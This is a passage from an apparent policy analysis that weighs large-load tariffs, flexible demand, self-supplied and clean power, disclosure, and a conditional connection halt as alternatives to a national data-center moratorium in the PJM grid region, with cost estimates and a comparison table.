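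Charging data centers only for the grid upgrades they need protects other customers less than it seems to. FERC generally doesn't let a utility charge a customer both for the upgrades it needs and for the average cost of the whole system. In a study that Exelon commissioned, Concentric warns that data centers could therefore pay for their upgrades and then claim an exemption from the ongoing charges. In its model, a data center that pays for its upgrades upfront has paid less in total than an ordinary customer after about seven years of operation, or after about 15 years if it pays for them over time.

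Concentric estimates that exempting 20,000 MW of new large customers in PJM this way would cost a typical household $23 to $33 a year. Over 30 years, the cost shifted to other customers is $1.7 million to $2.3 million per megawatt in present value, or $57,000 to $77,000 a year. This is less than a third of Exelon's $252,000, partly because Concentric subtracts what the data centers pay for upgrades and gives less weight to later years. Concentric also assumes that the data centers stay for all 30 years. One that paid upfront and closed after five years would have paid more than an ordinary customer, so upfront payment protects households better only if the data center closes early.

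A tariff can keep the cost of new lines and substations off household bills, and it discourages speculative requests. It doesn't prevent higher capacity prices in PJM or address water, fossil fuels or entry-level jobs. Similar pricing could work for water, though. A 2019 deal in Mesa, Arizona, let Google pay $6.08 per 1,000 gallons while residents paid $10.80, according to Food & Water Watch.

### New power and flexible demand

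In a region short of power, a data center can avoid raising other customers' prices mainly by bringing new supply or by using less power when supplies are tight.

A rule requiring data centers to supply their own power would have to require additional plants that open no later than the data center. Buying the output of an existing nuclear plant would not count. The rule would address electricity prices but could worsen pollution, because gas turbines are often the quickest option. Food & Water Watch reports that 35 turbines at xAI's Memphis site could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, with an estimated public health cost of $160 million.

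Flexible demand makes better use of existing power plants. Under the June 2026 rules for PJM, a data center paired with its own generation can choose a cheaper "non-firm" transmission service. In a shortage, PJM can cut off that data center's grid power before it cuts off customers with firm service. The data center must install controls that limit what it draws, and it loses the service if it fails twice to follow instructions or its controls malfunction twice.

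The potential savings are large because the shortage occurs at peak demand. PJM's July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short, and its demand forecast included 21,470 MW of data center demand. If just under a third of that demand could switch off when needed and PJM stopped buying capacity for it, the shortfall would roughly disappear. Cutting use for 50 hours a year would affect a data center less than 1 percent of the time.

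It is unclear how many operators would agree to draw less power from the grid during shortages. Food & Water Watch notes that operators have fought requirements to shut down at those times. Those that do agree may keep computing on diesel backup generators, which pollute far more than gas plants. Batteries would avoid that pollution. Drawing less power during shortages could also reduce water use on the hottest afternoons if the data centers computed less, but it would barely change annual electricity use and would not affect entry-level jobs.

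### Disclosure and clean-power requirements

Disclosure alone doesn't reduce any of the five harms, but the other remedies depend on it. A water utility can't plan for a data center's demand on the hottest day if the developer keeps its peak water use secret. Publishing power contracts would help regulators see who pays for what. FERC has told PJM to report every year on its new transmission services, including how often it cuts off flexible customers. Those reports should show whether flexible demand works in practice. Disclosure also costs little and doesn't require people to agree on whether data centers are good or bad.

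Clean-power requirements address fossil fuels most directly. As with the companies' voluntary contracts, the power would have to come from plants that wouldn't otherwise be built and that generate electricity when the data center uses it. Wind and solar farms would also reduce the water used to generate that electricity. Electricity prices could rise or fall, depending on what the clean power costs and whether it comes online in time. An overly strict requirement could act as a partial halt where developers can't get enough clean power.

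The table compares the remedies with a national halt on the letter's five subjects.

| Remedy | Electricity use | Water | Fossil fuels | Electricity prices | Entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National halt | Limits growth | Limits growth | Limits growth | Helps most where supply is short | Little effect, unless computing becomes scarce |
| Large-load tariff | Deters speculative requests | No effect | No effect | Covers grid costs, not capacity prices | No effect |
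| New self-supplied power | No reduction | Depends on the plant | Depends on the plant | Helps if the plant is additional | No effect |
| Flexible demand | Lower at the peak | May help on hot days | Small effect; diesel adds pollution | Lowers peak costs | No effect |
| Disclosure | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | No effect |
| Clean-power requirement | No reduction | Reduces indirect use | Strong if the plants are additional | Uncertain | No effect |

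A government could also combine the two approaches by refusing to connect any large data center until it meets certain conditions, such as a long-term contract with an exit fee, additional clean power or flexible demand, and a limit on peak water use. Developers who met the conditions could build right away, while the others would in effect face a halt. FERC (2026) has suggested a threshold of 50 MW at a single site for large customers in PJM. That threshold would exclude the server rooms that the letter might cover. The combined approach would keep much of a moratorium's leverage without requiring Congress to pass another law to end it. Its success would depend on strict conditions and on regulators willing to reject projects.
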